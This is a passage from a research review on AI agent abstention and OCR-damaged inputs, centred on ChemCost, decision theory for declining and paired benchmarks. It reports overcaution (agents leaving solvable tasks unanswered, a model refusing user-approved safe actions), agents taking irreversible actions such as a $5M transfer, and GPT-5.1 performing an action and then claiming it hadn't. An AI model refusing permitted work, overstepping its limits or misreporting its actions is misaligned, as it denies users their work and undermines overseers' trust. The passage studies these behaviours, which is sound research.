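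The result is budget exhaustion if the agent tries CH3l again, then "methyl l", then goes back to check the price of phenol, and so on until the program stops it at step 40. It is an explicit refusal if the agent replies after two failed searches that it can't identify CH3l and so can't price the reaction. It is active non-completion if the agent writes that it will now look for another name for CH3l but makes no tool call, so the program takes that sentence as the final response and finds no price in it.

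A chemist would see that turning phenol into anisole means adding a methyl group, and so would guess that CH3l is iodomethane. An agent that made the same guess would need only one more search.

Active non-completion is a leftover category, so it reveals little about what went wrong. It could include crashes, replies that reached the length limit, and perhaps the null answers the prompt asks for. The paper also gives no such breakdown for clean inputs. Qwen3.5-Plus left about 33 clean tasks unanswered, and those runs may have ended the same way as the 65 under noise.

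An agent can exhaust its turn budget while hardly searching at all. *OpenResearcher* (2026) describes a research agent that spent 71 turns announcing searches without making one. It finally searched on turn 72, judged the result irrelevant, and produced 28 more empty turns before reaching its limit of 100.

### Trouble reading the description

ChemCost suggests that format noise mainly disrupts the start of the task, when the agent has to find the chemicals, amounts, roles and product in the text. This is plausible, since prose removes the labels that separate a name from an amount. But the paper doesn't test this directly, and its stage-by-stage analysis of where runs fail covers only clean inputs.

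Another of their results suggests that agents often fail after they have recognized the ingredients. In a more detailed breakdown, precision (the share of listed ingredients that were correct) stayed high even when cost accuracy fell sharply. The team calls this a "recognition-computation gap", meaning that agents often identified plausible ingredients but didn't turn them into a complete calculation. Failure to recognize the ingredients therefore can't explain all the failed tasks.

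However, precision apparently excludes runs that produced no answer, since Qwen3.5-Plus had a precision of 100 percent on clean inputs even though it left 27 percent of those tasks unanswered. An agent can also get a perfect score by listing only the names it can read, for example by listing phenol and sodium carbonate but leaving out CH3l.

Missing answers may also account for much of the gap itself. The ratio of cost accuracy to precision fell from 0.64 for quantities in mol% to 0.26 for prose with OCR-like errors. Across the five agents, average coverage fell from 69 percent of tasks on clean inputs to 43 percent under format noise. If coverage fell by the same proportion in the finer breakdown, and nothing else changed, the ratio would drop to

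$$0.64 \times \frac{43}{69} \approx 0.40,$$

which is more than half of the observed fall.

Even recall, the share of the correct ingredients that the agent lists, can understate how well an agent reads. Under ChemCost's prompt, an agent that can't finish should return a null price and an empty ingredient list, so an agent that reads every ingredient correctly but can't find one price would get a recall of zero.

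One can partly correct for this by dividing recall by coverage. The result estimates recall among answered tasks, on the assumption that every unanswered task had an empty list:

| Agent | Recall, clean (%) | Recall, format noise (%) | Estimated recall when answering, clean (%) | Estimated recall when answering, format noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 54.3 | 20.4 | 75 | 44 |
| GPT-5 | 32.8 | 7.0 | 72 | 28 |
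| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.7 | 20.4 | 73 | 47 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44.1 | 17.0 | 68 | 56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38.5 | 27.8 | 42 | 40 |

By this estimate, empty lists explain nearly all of DeepSeek V4 Pro's fall in recall, but only part of the fall for the other four agents. Those four seem to have left out more ingredients even when they gave a price. They may have failed to read the ingredients, or copied damaged names that the scoring program couldn't match.

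The estimate is rough, and recall in ChemCost has other problems. Qwen3.5-Plus listed 98.4 percent of the ingredients on clean inputs without tools but only 54.3 percent with them, so low recall doesn't mean the model couldn't read the text. The stage analysis, which also counts correct ingredients in the agent's final list, gives DeepSeek V4 Pro 85.1 percent on clean inputs, more than twice its recall in the main results.

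Studies of document extraction show that a model can often find a field but copy the wrong value from it. *From Pixels to Pairs* measured both steps with Qwen2.5-7B. On scanned receipts, replacing clean text with OCR text hardly changed the share of fields the model found (99.5 to 99.4 percent), but the share of exactly correct values fell from 68.7 to 57.4 percent. On forms, where layout matters more, the share of fields found fell from 63.3 to 57.0 percent, and the share of exactly correct values fell by about half, from 50.4 to 24.8 percent.

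On one receipt, the OCR program placed the first price before the item it belonged to. Each later price then appeared next to the wrong item, and the model returned three wrong prices. The model didn't stop or report a problem, so layout errors don't necessarily lead to abstention.

Models sometimes leave a damaged field empty. *OCR-Based Field Extraction for Archaeological Pottery Metadata* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with fixed text patterns on descriptions of pottery. OCR errors affected the language model less overall, but it omitted measurements more often than the patterns did. An agent that omitted an amount from a reaction would have to guess it or give no answer.

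These extraction models are far smaller than ChemCost's frontier agents, but the results still suggest that reading problems contribute to the missing answers and don't explain why an agent stops.

### Failed searches

A failed search gives the agent an obvious problem to solve. Failed searches would also explain why new names caused so few abstentions, since a catalogue may list "TEA" but won't list "CH3l".

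Tool-call counts give some direct evidence that agents get stuck. For four of the five agents, failed runs used more tool calls than successful ones: 52 percent more for Qwen3.5-Plus, 38 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 36 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 7 percent for Kimi K2.5. Most of the extra calls were requests for supplier prices. ChemCost calls this "stuck retrieval", because the agent keeps asking for prices without settling on a pack to buy.

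However, these figures count runs that ended in a wrong price as failures. They also appear to come from clean inputs, so agents can evidently get stuck even when no names are damaged. GPT-5, by contrast, made about 14 percent fewer calls in failed runs, so it may have given up too early or guessed prices from memory.

Other experiments show agents repeating searches that can't succeed. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash often responded to a failed or empty result by repeating the exact same call. On two tests, it repeated a call in 30 to 45 percent of tasks when it planned one step at a time, as in a ReAct loop, but in only 1.9 and 5.9 percent when it planned the whole sequence in advance. The ReAct loop may therefore partly explain the exhausted budgets.

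*Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) defines a category of failure in which a tool returns "Not Found" and the agent "stops, loops, or gives up". These outcomes closely match ChemCost's three endings, which suggests that one kind of failed search could produce all of them, but the definition doesn't show how often this happens.

The main weakness of this explanation is that ChemCost's search tools may have worked despite some of the damage. The price tool accepts SMILES strings as well as names, so an agent that recognized iodomethane could look it up as `CI` instead of using the damaged name.

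#### False "no match" results in historical texts

Historians face a similar problem when they connect names in old newspapers to database records, a task called entity linking. Some people and places have no record, so the system must be able to return "no match". Returning "no match" for a name that does have a record is much the same mistake as an agent giving up on a purchasable chemical.

Santini, van Erp and Alam (2026), in *It's All About the Confidence*, tested a system that retrieves 20 to 50 possible records for a name from Wikidata, a public database. A language model then decides which one, if any, matches. On newspapers, between 44 and 84 percent of the system's "no match" results were correct, depending on the language and collection. On commentaries on classical Greek works, only about 10 percent were correct, partly because nearly every name there had a record.

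Santini and colleagues examined 100 of the system's errors. Prominent groups included false "no match" results and names linked to the wrong record because of OCR errors. This suggests that damaged names can lead to a wrong match as well as to no match.

OCR errors can also change which names a program finds in a text, and an entity linker can't find the record for a name the program missed. In a small pilot, *From OCR to Analysis* (Guo and Wei, 2026) ran a name-finding program on the same historical texts before and after correcting the OCR errors. The program found more mentions of names in the corrected text, and some names came out in a different form.

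*Musical Heritage Historical Entity Linking* (2025) found that OCR errors were more common in wrongly linked names than in correctly linked ones, for every model it tested. Damaged names may also be harder to link for other reasons, such as belonging to obscure musicians.

More recent systems still make both kinds of mistake. In *Beyond Single-Negative Preference* (2026), the retrieval step found the right record for 83 to 89 percent of the names that had one, but recognized only 17 to 41 percent of the names that had none, usually because it found a plausible record instead. The study still lists false "no match" results as an important limitation. But OCR damage is a small part of the problem there, since the error analysis puts only 79 names in the OCR category and 3,636 in a category for missing records and database gaps.

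Damaged names could thus plausibly sometimes produce false "no match" results in entity linking, but these studies don't show how often. They also don't show that an agent would abandon a whole task after getting one.

### Loss of confidence

An agent might also abstain because visible damage makes it less confident. A string such as "CH3l" looks wrong, but a plausible error, such as 25 g in place of 2.5 g, shows no sign of damage. Xu and colleagues found that agents expressed no doubt in 27 of 30 failed runs with altered information, which fits the idea that plausible errors don't make agents less confident.

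There is good evidence that confidence can control abstention. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured its confidence from the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. They then asked the same questions with an option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 percent of them, and its earlier confidence predicted which ones much better than question difficulty did. At 77 percent confidence, it was about equally likely to answer or abstain.

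To test whether confidence causally affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B, while it was answering. They measured how its activity differed between questions where it was more and less confident, then added or subtracted that difference. The model abstained 66.5 percent of the time with the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0 percent with the strongest push toward high confidence. About two-thirds of the effect came from a shift in confidence between answering and abstaining, and another quarter from a change in how the model acted on a given level of confidence.

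This experiment used clean questions, so it doesn't show that damaged text lowers confidence. Other studies suggest that confidence often falls too little:

- In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), corrupting two of a question's three inputs lowered average accuracy to about 61 percent, but every model's average confidence stayed at 78 percent or higher. When the models reasoned step by step, most were close to 100 percent confident however many inputs were corrupted.
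- *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested Laya, a model that assigns a decision to each thing a user says. The researchers looked for typing errors that would change its decisions, and found that a few could reverse even confident ones.
- *Unsure but Certain* (2026) gave school mathematics problems to LLaDA, a language model that works differently from most. With swapped characters, its accuracy was 37 percent, and its confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. With real human typing errors that left the numbers alone, its accuracy was 76.5 percent and its confidence suffered less.

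None of these tests involved an agent whose search had just failed, and a failed search may be a much stronger warning than a misspelled word. Damaged text may therefore lower confidence mainly by making searches fail, in which case the two explanations would overlap. Kimi K2.5's 60 refusals are the best candidates for this explanation, but the paper doesn't report their wording.

### The null answer and the ban on questions

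An agent that can't read "CH3l" may give no answer because ChemCost's prompt forbids questions but allows a null answer.

An extra answer option can be enough to make models abstain on questions they could otherwise answer. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models logic problems whose answer was always true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option led the models to choose it 34.5 percent of the time and lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, such as "Cerulean", had a similar effect. One model's output described using the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty".

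Ling and colleagues then removed the option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66 percent right. This is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing would get half of them right. If the models knew a share $k$ of the answers and guessed the rest, then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{2} = 0.66,$$

so $k$ is 0.32. About a third of these abstentions may have hidden an answer that the model could work out. The models also scored about 79 percent on the full set of questions without the extra option, so they did tend to abstain on the harder ones.

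The written reasoning also suggests that some abstentions were unnecessary. In 40.6 percent of cases where the models chose "Unknown", a separate program judged that their reasoning had reached the correct answer. When asked why they had abstained, the models nearly always replied that the question had no answer.

The effect may not carry over to ChemCost. On ordinary questions with four options, adding "Unknown" led to abstention in at most 7.4 percent of cases and usually did little harm to accuracy. The answer in ChemCost is also a price, which is quite different from a choice between true and false.

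The form of the instructions may also matter, based on results from the entity linking study. Santini and colleagues compared a single prompt that asked the model to choose a record or return nothing with two prompts, the first of which asked only whether any record matched. Asking separately whether a record matched generally helped where many names had no record. On the classical commentaries, where few names lacked a record, it tended to produce too many "no match" results, and the system's score on the French texts fell from 0.635 to 0.57.

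The option to give a null answer can't by itself explain the effect of format noise, because the prompt offered it with clean inputs too. It could help explain why agents left 31 percent of the clean tasks unanswered, and it could lead agents to stop after a failed search. It can't explain the runs that reached the step limit, because those agents never gave a null answer.

### How readily each model declines

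Models differ greatly in how readily they abstain, even under identical instructions. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight recent models 194 questions about Arctic science, each with four answers and the option "I abstain from answering". When the correct answer was among the four, the abstention rates were:

| Model | Abstention (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0 |
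| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2 |
| Two Gemini models | 6.0 to 6.4 |
| Three Claude models | 36.1 to 48.5 |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0 |

OpenAI's models had both the lowest and the highest abstention rates, so a model's maker is a poor predictor of how often it abstains. When Wilcox and colleagues replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, which made abstention the right choice, the average abstention rate rose by only 5 points. The increase was statistically significant for only two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. Abstention depended far more on a model's general tendency to abstain than on whether a correct answer was available.

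In ChemCost, abstention rates on clean inputs vary similarly widely, from 7.4 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 54.5 percent for GPT-5. Format noise raised these rates more uniformly, by 21 to 34 percentage points. Each model's tendency to decline may therefore explain much of its rate on clean inputs, while something about the noise increased abstention in all five models.

That readiness to decline might also explain why Kimi K2.5 refused where DeepSeek V4 Pro kept searching. But this explanation nearly restates the result, because researchers infer a model's readiness to decline from how often it declines. To learn which part of training is responsible, they would need to compare versions of the model trained in different ways.

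Some of the differences may also come from the setup. ChemCost kept the prompt and tools the same, but the limit on response length varied between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, and some providers didn't allow control over randomness. A model that writes long reasoning could reach the token limit before it gives a price.

### An experiment to separate the causes

ChemCost shows that its format noise raised abstention for all five agents with this prompt, these tools and a 40-step limit, but it doesn't show why. Failed searches seem the most likely trigger, because they would affect every agent and could lead to any of the endings. This inference would be wrong if the search tools tolerated most of the damage.

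The experiment suggested earlier would vary the layout, the characters and the search tools. To test the other explanations as well, researchers could add two more changes:

- the step limit (40 or 80)
- the null answer (offered, or replaced with an instruction to always give a best estimate)

Two versions of each of the five changes make 32 combinations, so testing each agent on 121 reactions would take 3,872 runs. That is about five times the 726 runs that ChemCost's six conditions would require. The comparison would be fairly precise because every run would contribute to the estimate for each of the five changes.

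The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Trouble reading the description | Prose raises abstention even when every character is correct |
| Failed searches | Damaged characters raise abstention much more with exact search than with tolerant search |
| Too few steps | Doubling the limit turns exhausted runs into answers |
| Loss of confidence | Damaged characters still raise abstention when the tolerant search finds the right chemical |
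| The null answer | Removing it lowers abstention, and a fair share of the new answers are correct |
| Readiness to decline | The same agents abstain most often in nearly all 32 combinations |

The team would need to record every failed search and final response, and count null answers separately from crashes. In other runs without tools, they could ask each agent only to list the ingredients and amounts. If an agent can list them all from the damaged text but abstains when it has to find their prices, it isn't abstaining because it can't read the text.

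Another experiment could test confidence more directly by comparing a corrupted formula that looks wrong with one that looks plausible. It could change FeCl3 to either FeC13 or FeCl2, keeping the correct molecular weight so the agent could repair either one. If a formula that looks wrong lowers confidence, FeC13 should cause more abstentions, even when the search tool recognizes it, and FeCl2 should cause more wrong prices.

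The effect of one factor may also depend on another. Removing the null answer might make no difference when searches succeed and a large difference when they fail. An average over all 32 combinations would hide this, so the researchers should compare the effect of the null answer with and without failed searches. They should do this separately for each agent, because a longer step limit might help DeepSeek V4 Pro but not an agent that stops after two searches.

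## When is giving no answer the right response?

An agent should give no answer when its chance of being right is too low to justify the harm a wrong answer would do. The cutoff depends on the value of a correct answer, the harm from a wrong one, and the harm from leaving the task undone.

### The decision rule

Suppose a correct answer gains $b$, a wrong answer costs $w$ and a missing answer costs $a$. If the agent has a probability $p$ of being right, answering is worth on average $pb - (1-p)w$, while giving no answer is always worth $-a$. Answering is better when

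$$pb - (1-p)w > -a, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{w-a}{b+w}.$$

For the purchasing agent, a correct price might gain 1 point. A wrong price might cost 4, because the laboratory then orders the wrong thing, and a missing price might cost 1, because a chemist has to look it up. The threshold is then

$$\frac{4-1}{1+4} = 0.6.$$

If the agent has a 70 percent chance of being right, the expected score for answering is $0.7 - 1.2 = -0.5$ points, which is better than the $-1$ for no answer. At 50 percent, the expected score falls to $-1.5$, so the agent should give no answer.

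The idea goes back to early work on OCR. The first work that *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) cites is a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on the best way to recognize characters. A program that reads forms can pass an ambiguous character to a human typist instead of guessing. In Chow's later version of the rule, which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains, the penalty is 1 for a mistake, 0 for a correct answer and $c$ for a rejection. If $c$ is 0.2, the program should answer only when it is more than 80 percent sure. The formula above gives the same threshold with $b=0$, $w=1$ and $a=0.2$.

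ChemCost's accuracy score, CTA, gives wrong and missing prices the same score, so $w$ and $a$ are equal and the threshold is zero. A guess always scores at least as well as no answer. But the prompt in *Can Agents Price a Reaction?* allows a null answer and gives no scoring rule for it, so an agent cannot work out the right threshold.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten popular language model tests and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The paper proposes that each question state a confidence target $t$, with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a mistake and zero for no answer. With that penalty, the rule's threshold for answering is exactly $t$. A target of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, and a target of 0.9 means 9 points.

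### Three damaged orders

The probabilities in this table are invented, but they show how the rule treats different kinds of damage:

| Input | Chance of being right | Threshold | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lodomethane" | 0.98 | 0.6 | Answer |
| "TEA", with two equally likely meanings | 0.5 | 0.6 | No answer |
| A dose of "0.?5 mg", with one digit unreadable | 0.9 | 0.98 | No answer |

The misspelling is easy to repair, so abstaining would withhold a nearly certain answer. The agent should still report that it read the name as iodomethane, so the buyer can object. As Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out, an agent that proceeds silently leaves no record of its assumption.

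The threshold for answering is higher for the dose because a mistake could injure someone. Suppose 0.25 mg is the usual dose, so the missing digit is a 2 with 90 percent probability. If a wrong dose loses 100 points instead of 4, the threshold rises to $99/101$, or about 98 percent, so 90 percent is not enough. The same probability would be enough to price an ordinary chemical.

With TEA, the rule concerns the chance that the answer is right, which can be higher than the chance of picking the right chemical. If there is a 40 percent chance that triethylamine and triethanolamine cost about the same, the agent's chance of quoting a correct price is

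$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7.$$

That is enough to quote a price, but not to place the order.

The costs of wrong and missing answers are hard to estimate because a wrong answer may never be noticed, while a missing one is obvious. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, reports a similar problem with filtering scanned books for OCR damage. None of the filtering rules could detect errors that turned one valid word into another. The damage score also flagged 29 percent of a collection of readable classical texts, because their old vocabulary looked like garbled text. A company that judges its agent by complaints will probably underestimate the cost of wrong answers, because users don't report errors they haven't noticed.

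### Asking a question

Often the agent can also ask. Suppose a question costs $q$ in time and annoyance, and the reply settles the matter. Asking is then worth $b - q$. It beats guessing when

$$q < (1-p)(b+w),$$

and it beats giving no answer when $q < a+b$. With the purchasing agent's original costs, asking what TEA means is worthwhile if the question costs less than 2 points. Asking whether "lodomethane" means iodomethane is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.1. An agent that asked about every misspelling would soon be more trouble than it saved.

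A useful question also has to be specific. In an example from Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, a user tells a payroll agent to "give Sarah a bonus". The agent should ask which Sarah, how much and why, because the payroll tool requires those details. They also recommend a single limited check for cases where the agent can't confirm something, such as whether its last action worked.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests this skill directly. Human annotators removed or obscured three to five important pieces of information in each task, and the agent was given a tool for asking a simulated person questions. The tool supplies a missing piece only if the agent asks about that piece, so a general request for more information gets nothing. ChemCost bans questions, so the agent must choose between a guess and a null answer even for TEA.

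### Coverage, selective accuracy and calibration

Answering fewer tasks (lower coverage) makes the remaining answers more reliable (higher selective accuracy) only if the agent withholds mainly answers that are likely to be wrong.

Suppose an agent receives 100 orders. Fifty are clear, and it would price 48 of them correctly. The other 50 are damaged, and it would price 20 of those correctly. The table compares four policies, using the same costs as before:

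| Policy | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Selective accuracy (%) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 68 | 32 | 0 | 68 | −60 |
| Answer only the clear orders | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96 | −10 |
| Answer a random half | 34 | 16 | 50 | 68 | −80 |
| Answer only the damaged orders | 20 | 30 | 50 | 40 | −150 |

Three of the policies have the same coverage, but only one improves on answering everything. Under CTA, answering everything would win.

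An agent could drift toward the worst policy by stopping at visible errors it could have repaired and continuing past errors that look like ordinary text. ChemCost's agents seem closer to abstaining at random, since their estimated selective accuracy under format noise didn't clearly rise as their coverage fell.

To choose well, an agent needs to be calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its success rate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast. If an agent is 70 percent confident but right only 40 percent of the time, it will answer and lose an average of 2 points per order, although giving no answer would lose only 1. If it is 50 percent confident but right 80 percent of the time, it will abstain and lose 1 point per order, although answering would break even on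 average.

Calibration isn't enough by itself. In the example above, an agent that reported 68 percent confidence for every order would be perfectly calibrated, but it couldn't tell the clear orders from the damaged ones.

*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Chow's rule works poorly when the probability estimates are far off. The paper also describes an earlier proposal to use a separate threshold for each class of data. An agent could use one threshold for names and another for quantities if its confidence is more reliable for one than the other.

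When a model reads text in an image, its confidence is a weak guide to whether it should answer. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) used several measures of confidence to decide when Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model, should abstain. The probabilities the model assigned to its own words led to the right decision 66.9 percent of the time, averaged over four tests. Asking the model how confident it was did worse, at 60.4 percent. Classifiers trained on the internal activity of the models in the study improved on the best confidence measure by 7.6 percent, so that activity contains some information about reading errors that the models' outputs don't show.

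### Why tests need pairs

An agent that declines everything would get a perfect score on a test containing only tasks it should decline, while a test with only solvable tasks would not penalize an agent that never declines. AgentAbstain, the test by Liu and colleagues, includes both kinds of task in 263 pairs. One task in each pair is sound, and the other differs by a single change that makes abstention correct, such as a missing detail, a contradictory record or a broken tool.

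An agent passes a pair only if it acts on the sound task and abstains on the altered one. An agent that always acts or always abstains therefore scores zero. One that abstains at random with probability $r$ passes a pair with probability $r(1-r)$, which is at most 25 percent.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 17 models, passed 59.5 percent of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4 percent. Gemini acted correctly on more of the sound tasks (90.5 percent, compared with 76.5 percent for Opus), but Opus abstained correctly on more of the altered ones (79.0 percent, compared with 65.4 percent). Opus was the only model that did better at abstaining than at acting. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6 percent of the sound tasks and abstained correctly on 59.1 percent of the altered ones.

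Some agents took an irreversible step before they declined, including seven models that cancelled the flight mentioned earlier. In about 10 percent of the altered tasks that involved changing something, GPT-5.1 took the critical action and then claimed it hadn't. Three models tried to send a bank transfer of 5 million dollars, which failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. Declining afterward does little good, so an agent has to apply the decision rule before each action it can't undo.

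Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also used matched scenarios and found that models both carried out hazardous actions and failed to carry out safe ones. Without special instructions, Llama 3.1 8B blocked 50.8 percent of the hazardous actions and carried out 91.7 percent of the safe ones. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked 61.7 percent of the hazardous actions but carried out 29.2 percent (seven of 24) of the safe ones, even though the user had explicitly approved them. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 24 safe scenarios.

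### Answering when no answer exists

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Many of the questions had no definite answer because they lacked a key fact, rested on a false premise or concerned something nobody knows. One example is "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" The dose depends on the dog's weight, so a model should ask for it.

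The main measure was abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Precision, the share of abstentions that were correct, falls when a model abstains too much. If an agent should abstain on 50 orders but abstains on only 40 of them and on 20 others, its recall is 80 percent and its precision is 67 percent. The models generally had high precision, so their main fault was answering too often.

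Training models to reason made this worse. Two reasoning models abstained 24 percent less on average than the models they were built from, and letting one of them reason longer improved its accuracy but generally not its abstention. The models often invented the missing fact, and they sometimes expressed doubt in their written reasoning but not in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can register internally that a problem is unsolvable and still fail to abstain. The models in AbstentionBench, such as GPT-4o and o1, are well behind current ones, but AgentAbstain found a similar tendency in newer agents.

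Instructions can change how often an agent abstains without making it much better at recognizing when it should. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The agents made unnecessary changes in 35 to 65 percent of cases. When told to check for the bug first and leave the code alone if it was gone, GPT-5.4 mini correctly abstained in 88.5 percent of cases, up from 60.5 percent.

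But when an earlier fix was incomplete or wrong, the same instruction also raised the model's rate of incorrect abstention from 77.3 to 93.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. The instruction didn't reduce either model's success on bugs that nobody had tried to fix, so it mainly caused errors on code that looked fixed but wasn't.

### Stopping too early and too late

An agent's chance of success changes as it works, so it may have to apply the decision rule again after each search. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this by placing obstacles in software repair tasks. Some required outside help, such as a folder the agent had no permission to change, while others disappeared if the agent tried again.

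For each lasting obstacle, the researchers defined what evidence the agent needed to conclude it was stuck. If an edit was refused, for example, the agent also had to try and fail to change the permissions. They counted stopping before that point as premature and continuing long after it as over-persistence.

Across eight models, agents gathered sufficient evidence in 98.6 percent of the runs that needed outside help, yet 33.5 percent used all 80 steps. The evidence was usually complete after seven or eight steps. Giving agents a tool for requesting human help reduced the share of runs that exhausted their step budget from 34.0 to 6.7 percent, but it also led to a few premature requests on tasks where the agent would have recovered on its own.

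The same distinction applies to a chemical order. One failed search for "lodomethane" isn't a good reason to stop, because a search for the correct name, "iodomethane", would succeed. For "FeCl", the agent might check both iron chlorides and find nothing in the order that shows which one is meant. It then has enough evidence to ask or decline, and more searches won't help.

### Too much abstention and too little

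ChemCost's agents often gave no answer to solvable tasks, while the agents in AgentAbstain often went ahead with tasks they should have declined. These results may look contradictory, but four models took part in both studies and showed both faults. The last three columns of the table cover only pairs in which the agent completed the sound task:

| Agent | Unanswered in ChemCost with format noise (%) | Abstained after a tool failure (%) | Abstained on conflicting evidence (%) | Abstained on contradictory instructions (%) |
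|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 | 48.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 69.4 | 56.2 | 16.7 | 25.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.0 | 87.1 | 31.5 | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 29.8 | 46.4 | 34.6 | 22.1 |

All four agents abstained more often after a tool failed than when the evidence or instructions conflicted. A failed tool blocks the next step, so the agent has to respond to it, but an agent that finds two conflicting records can pick one and continue. In altered tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74 percent of the failures came after a tool result had shown the agent the problem.

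This suggests that agents respond more to whether they can continue than to whether they should. In AgentAbstain, stopping after a tool failure is correct because the failure makes the task impossible. In ChemCost, a failed search for a garbled name may only mean that the agent should try another spelling. An agent that stops after any failed tool call would therefore do well on AgentAbstain but abstain needlessly on ChemCost.

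The comparison is rough because each type of problem in AgentAbstain has fewer than 40 pairs, and the two studies used different prompts, tools and definitions of abstention.

Still, damaged text doesn't seem to cause much abstention when nothing blocks the agent. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) tested MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, on questions about medical images. When the researchers blacked out the entire question but left the image and answer options, the model chose "I don't know" only 3.1 percent of the time. It had no search that could fail, and it could always pick one of the options.

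### A paired test for OCR damage

No study described here pairs repairable OCR damage with irreparable damage in an agent's task. Such a test could use sets of four orders, such as these for iron(III) chloride:

| | Molecular weight given (162.2) | Molecular weight missing |
|---|---|---|
| "FeCl3" | Give the price | Give the price |
| "FeCl", with the digit lost | Give the price of FeCl3 | Ask which chloride, or decline |

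The two orders in the bottom row have the same damaged name and differ only in whether they include the clue that makes it repairable. An agent that abstains whenever a name looks damaged would fail the order with the clue. An agent that abstains whenever a field is missing would fail the order for "FeCl3" without a weight. An agent that abstains at random with probability $r$ would pass the whole set with probability $r(1-r)^3$, which is at most about 10.5 percent.

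The hardest part would be deciding which damage is irreparable, because the rest of the reaction might reveal which chloride the chemist used, even without the weight. Chemists who haven't seen the original should try to solve each damaged order with the same tools as the agent, and the test should include only the sets where they agree. No agent could detect an error that leaves no trace, such as "FeCl2" with no molecular weight, so the researchers should report the resulting wrong prices but not count them as failures to abstain.

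The agent would also need to be able to ask a simulated buyer questions. As in HiL-Bench, the buyer could answer only relevant questions, in this case those about the chloride. Only a refusal or a relevant question should count as correct abstention. With 400 sets, the margin of error on the share of sets passed would be at most about 5 percentage points.

Whether a page is readable also depends on the software that reads it. *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026) tested one language model on the same tasks using clean digital documents and artificially degraded scans. The model scored 0.825 with the clean documents, 0.756 when a vision-language model read the scans, and 0.244 when Tesseract, a traditional OCR program, read them. Tesseract also garbled the labels that identified each piece of evidence, so none matched the correct ones.

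A paired test should therefore use the same OCR program throughout and give the chemists the same transcription as the agent. It should also include some real scans, because the artificial damage in that study didn't reproduce the full drop in performance on real ones.

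## What can reduce failures caused by corrupted input?

Several remedies work, but many of them can also turn a missing answer into a wrong one. The best evidence is for repairing the input before the agent receives it. Strong language models remove a good share of OCR errors, and converting an intact file to another format can restore accuracy lost to the original format. A more tolerant search tool would more directly address the most likely cause of ChemCost's missing answers, but ChemCost didn't compare strict and tolerant search.

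### Correcting OCR errors

A language model can correct the OCR output in a separate step, with instructions to repair the text but not rewrite it. If the correction succeeds, the agent receives "Iodomethane" instead of "lodomethane" and the search works.

Konstantinidis, Zahiragic and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems*, tested this on Swiss newspapers from 1762 to 2001. They transcribed 94 snippets by hand, ran five OCR programs on them and had ten language models correct each program's output. The table gives the character error rate (CER) before correction, after correction by the best model for that program, and after correction by Qwen3 32B, one of the smaller models:

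| OCR program | Uncorrected (%) | Best correction (%) | Qwen3 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EasyOCR | 10.88 | 3.41 | 7.63 |
| Tesseract | 9.34 | 6.24 | 9.09 |
| Azure Document Intelligence | 4.63 | 2.23 | 4.42 |
| Apple Vision | 3.66 | 2.46 | 4.80 |
| Google Document AI | 2.90 | 1.53 | 3.42 |

The lowest rate, 1.53 percent, came from Qwen3.7 Max correcting the output of Google's program. That output already had the fewest errors of the five, and correction removed about half of them.

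Correction by Qwen3 32B and GPT-4o made the two cleanest outputs worse. Konstantinidis and colleagues explain that smaller models tend to add text when they should only repair it. *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (2026) similarly reports that correction helped most on moderately to very noisy text and risked needless edits to nearly correct text. It therefore makes sense to correct only the passages that look damaged.

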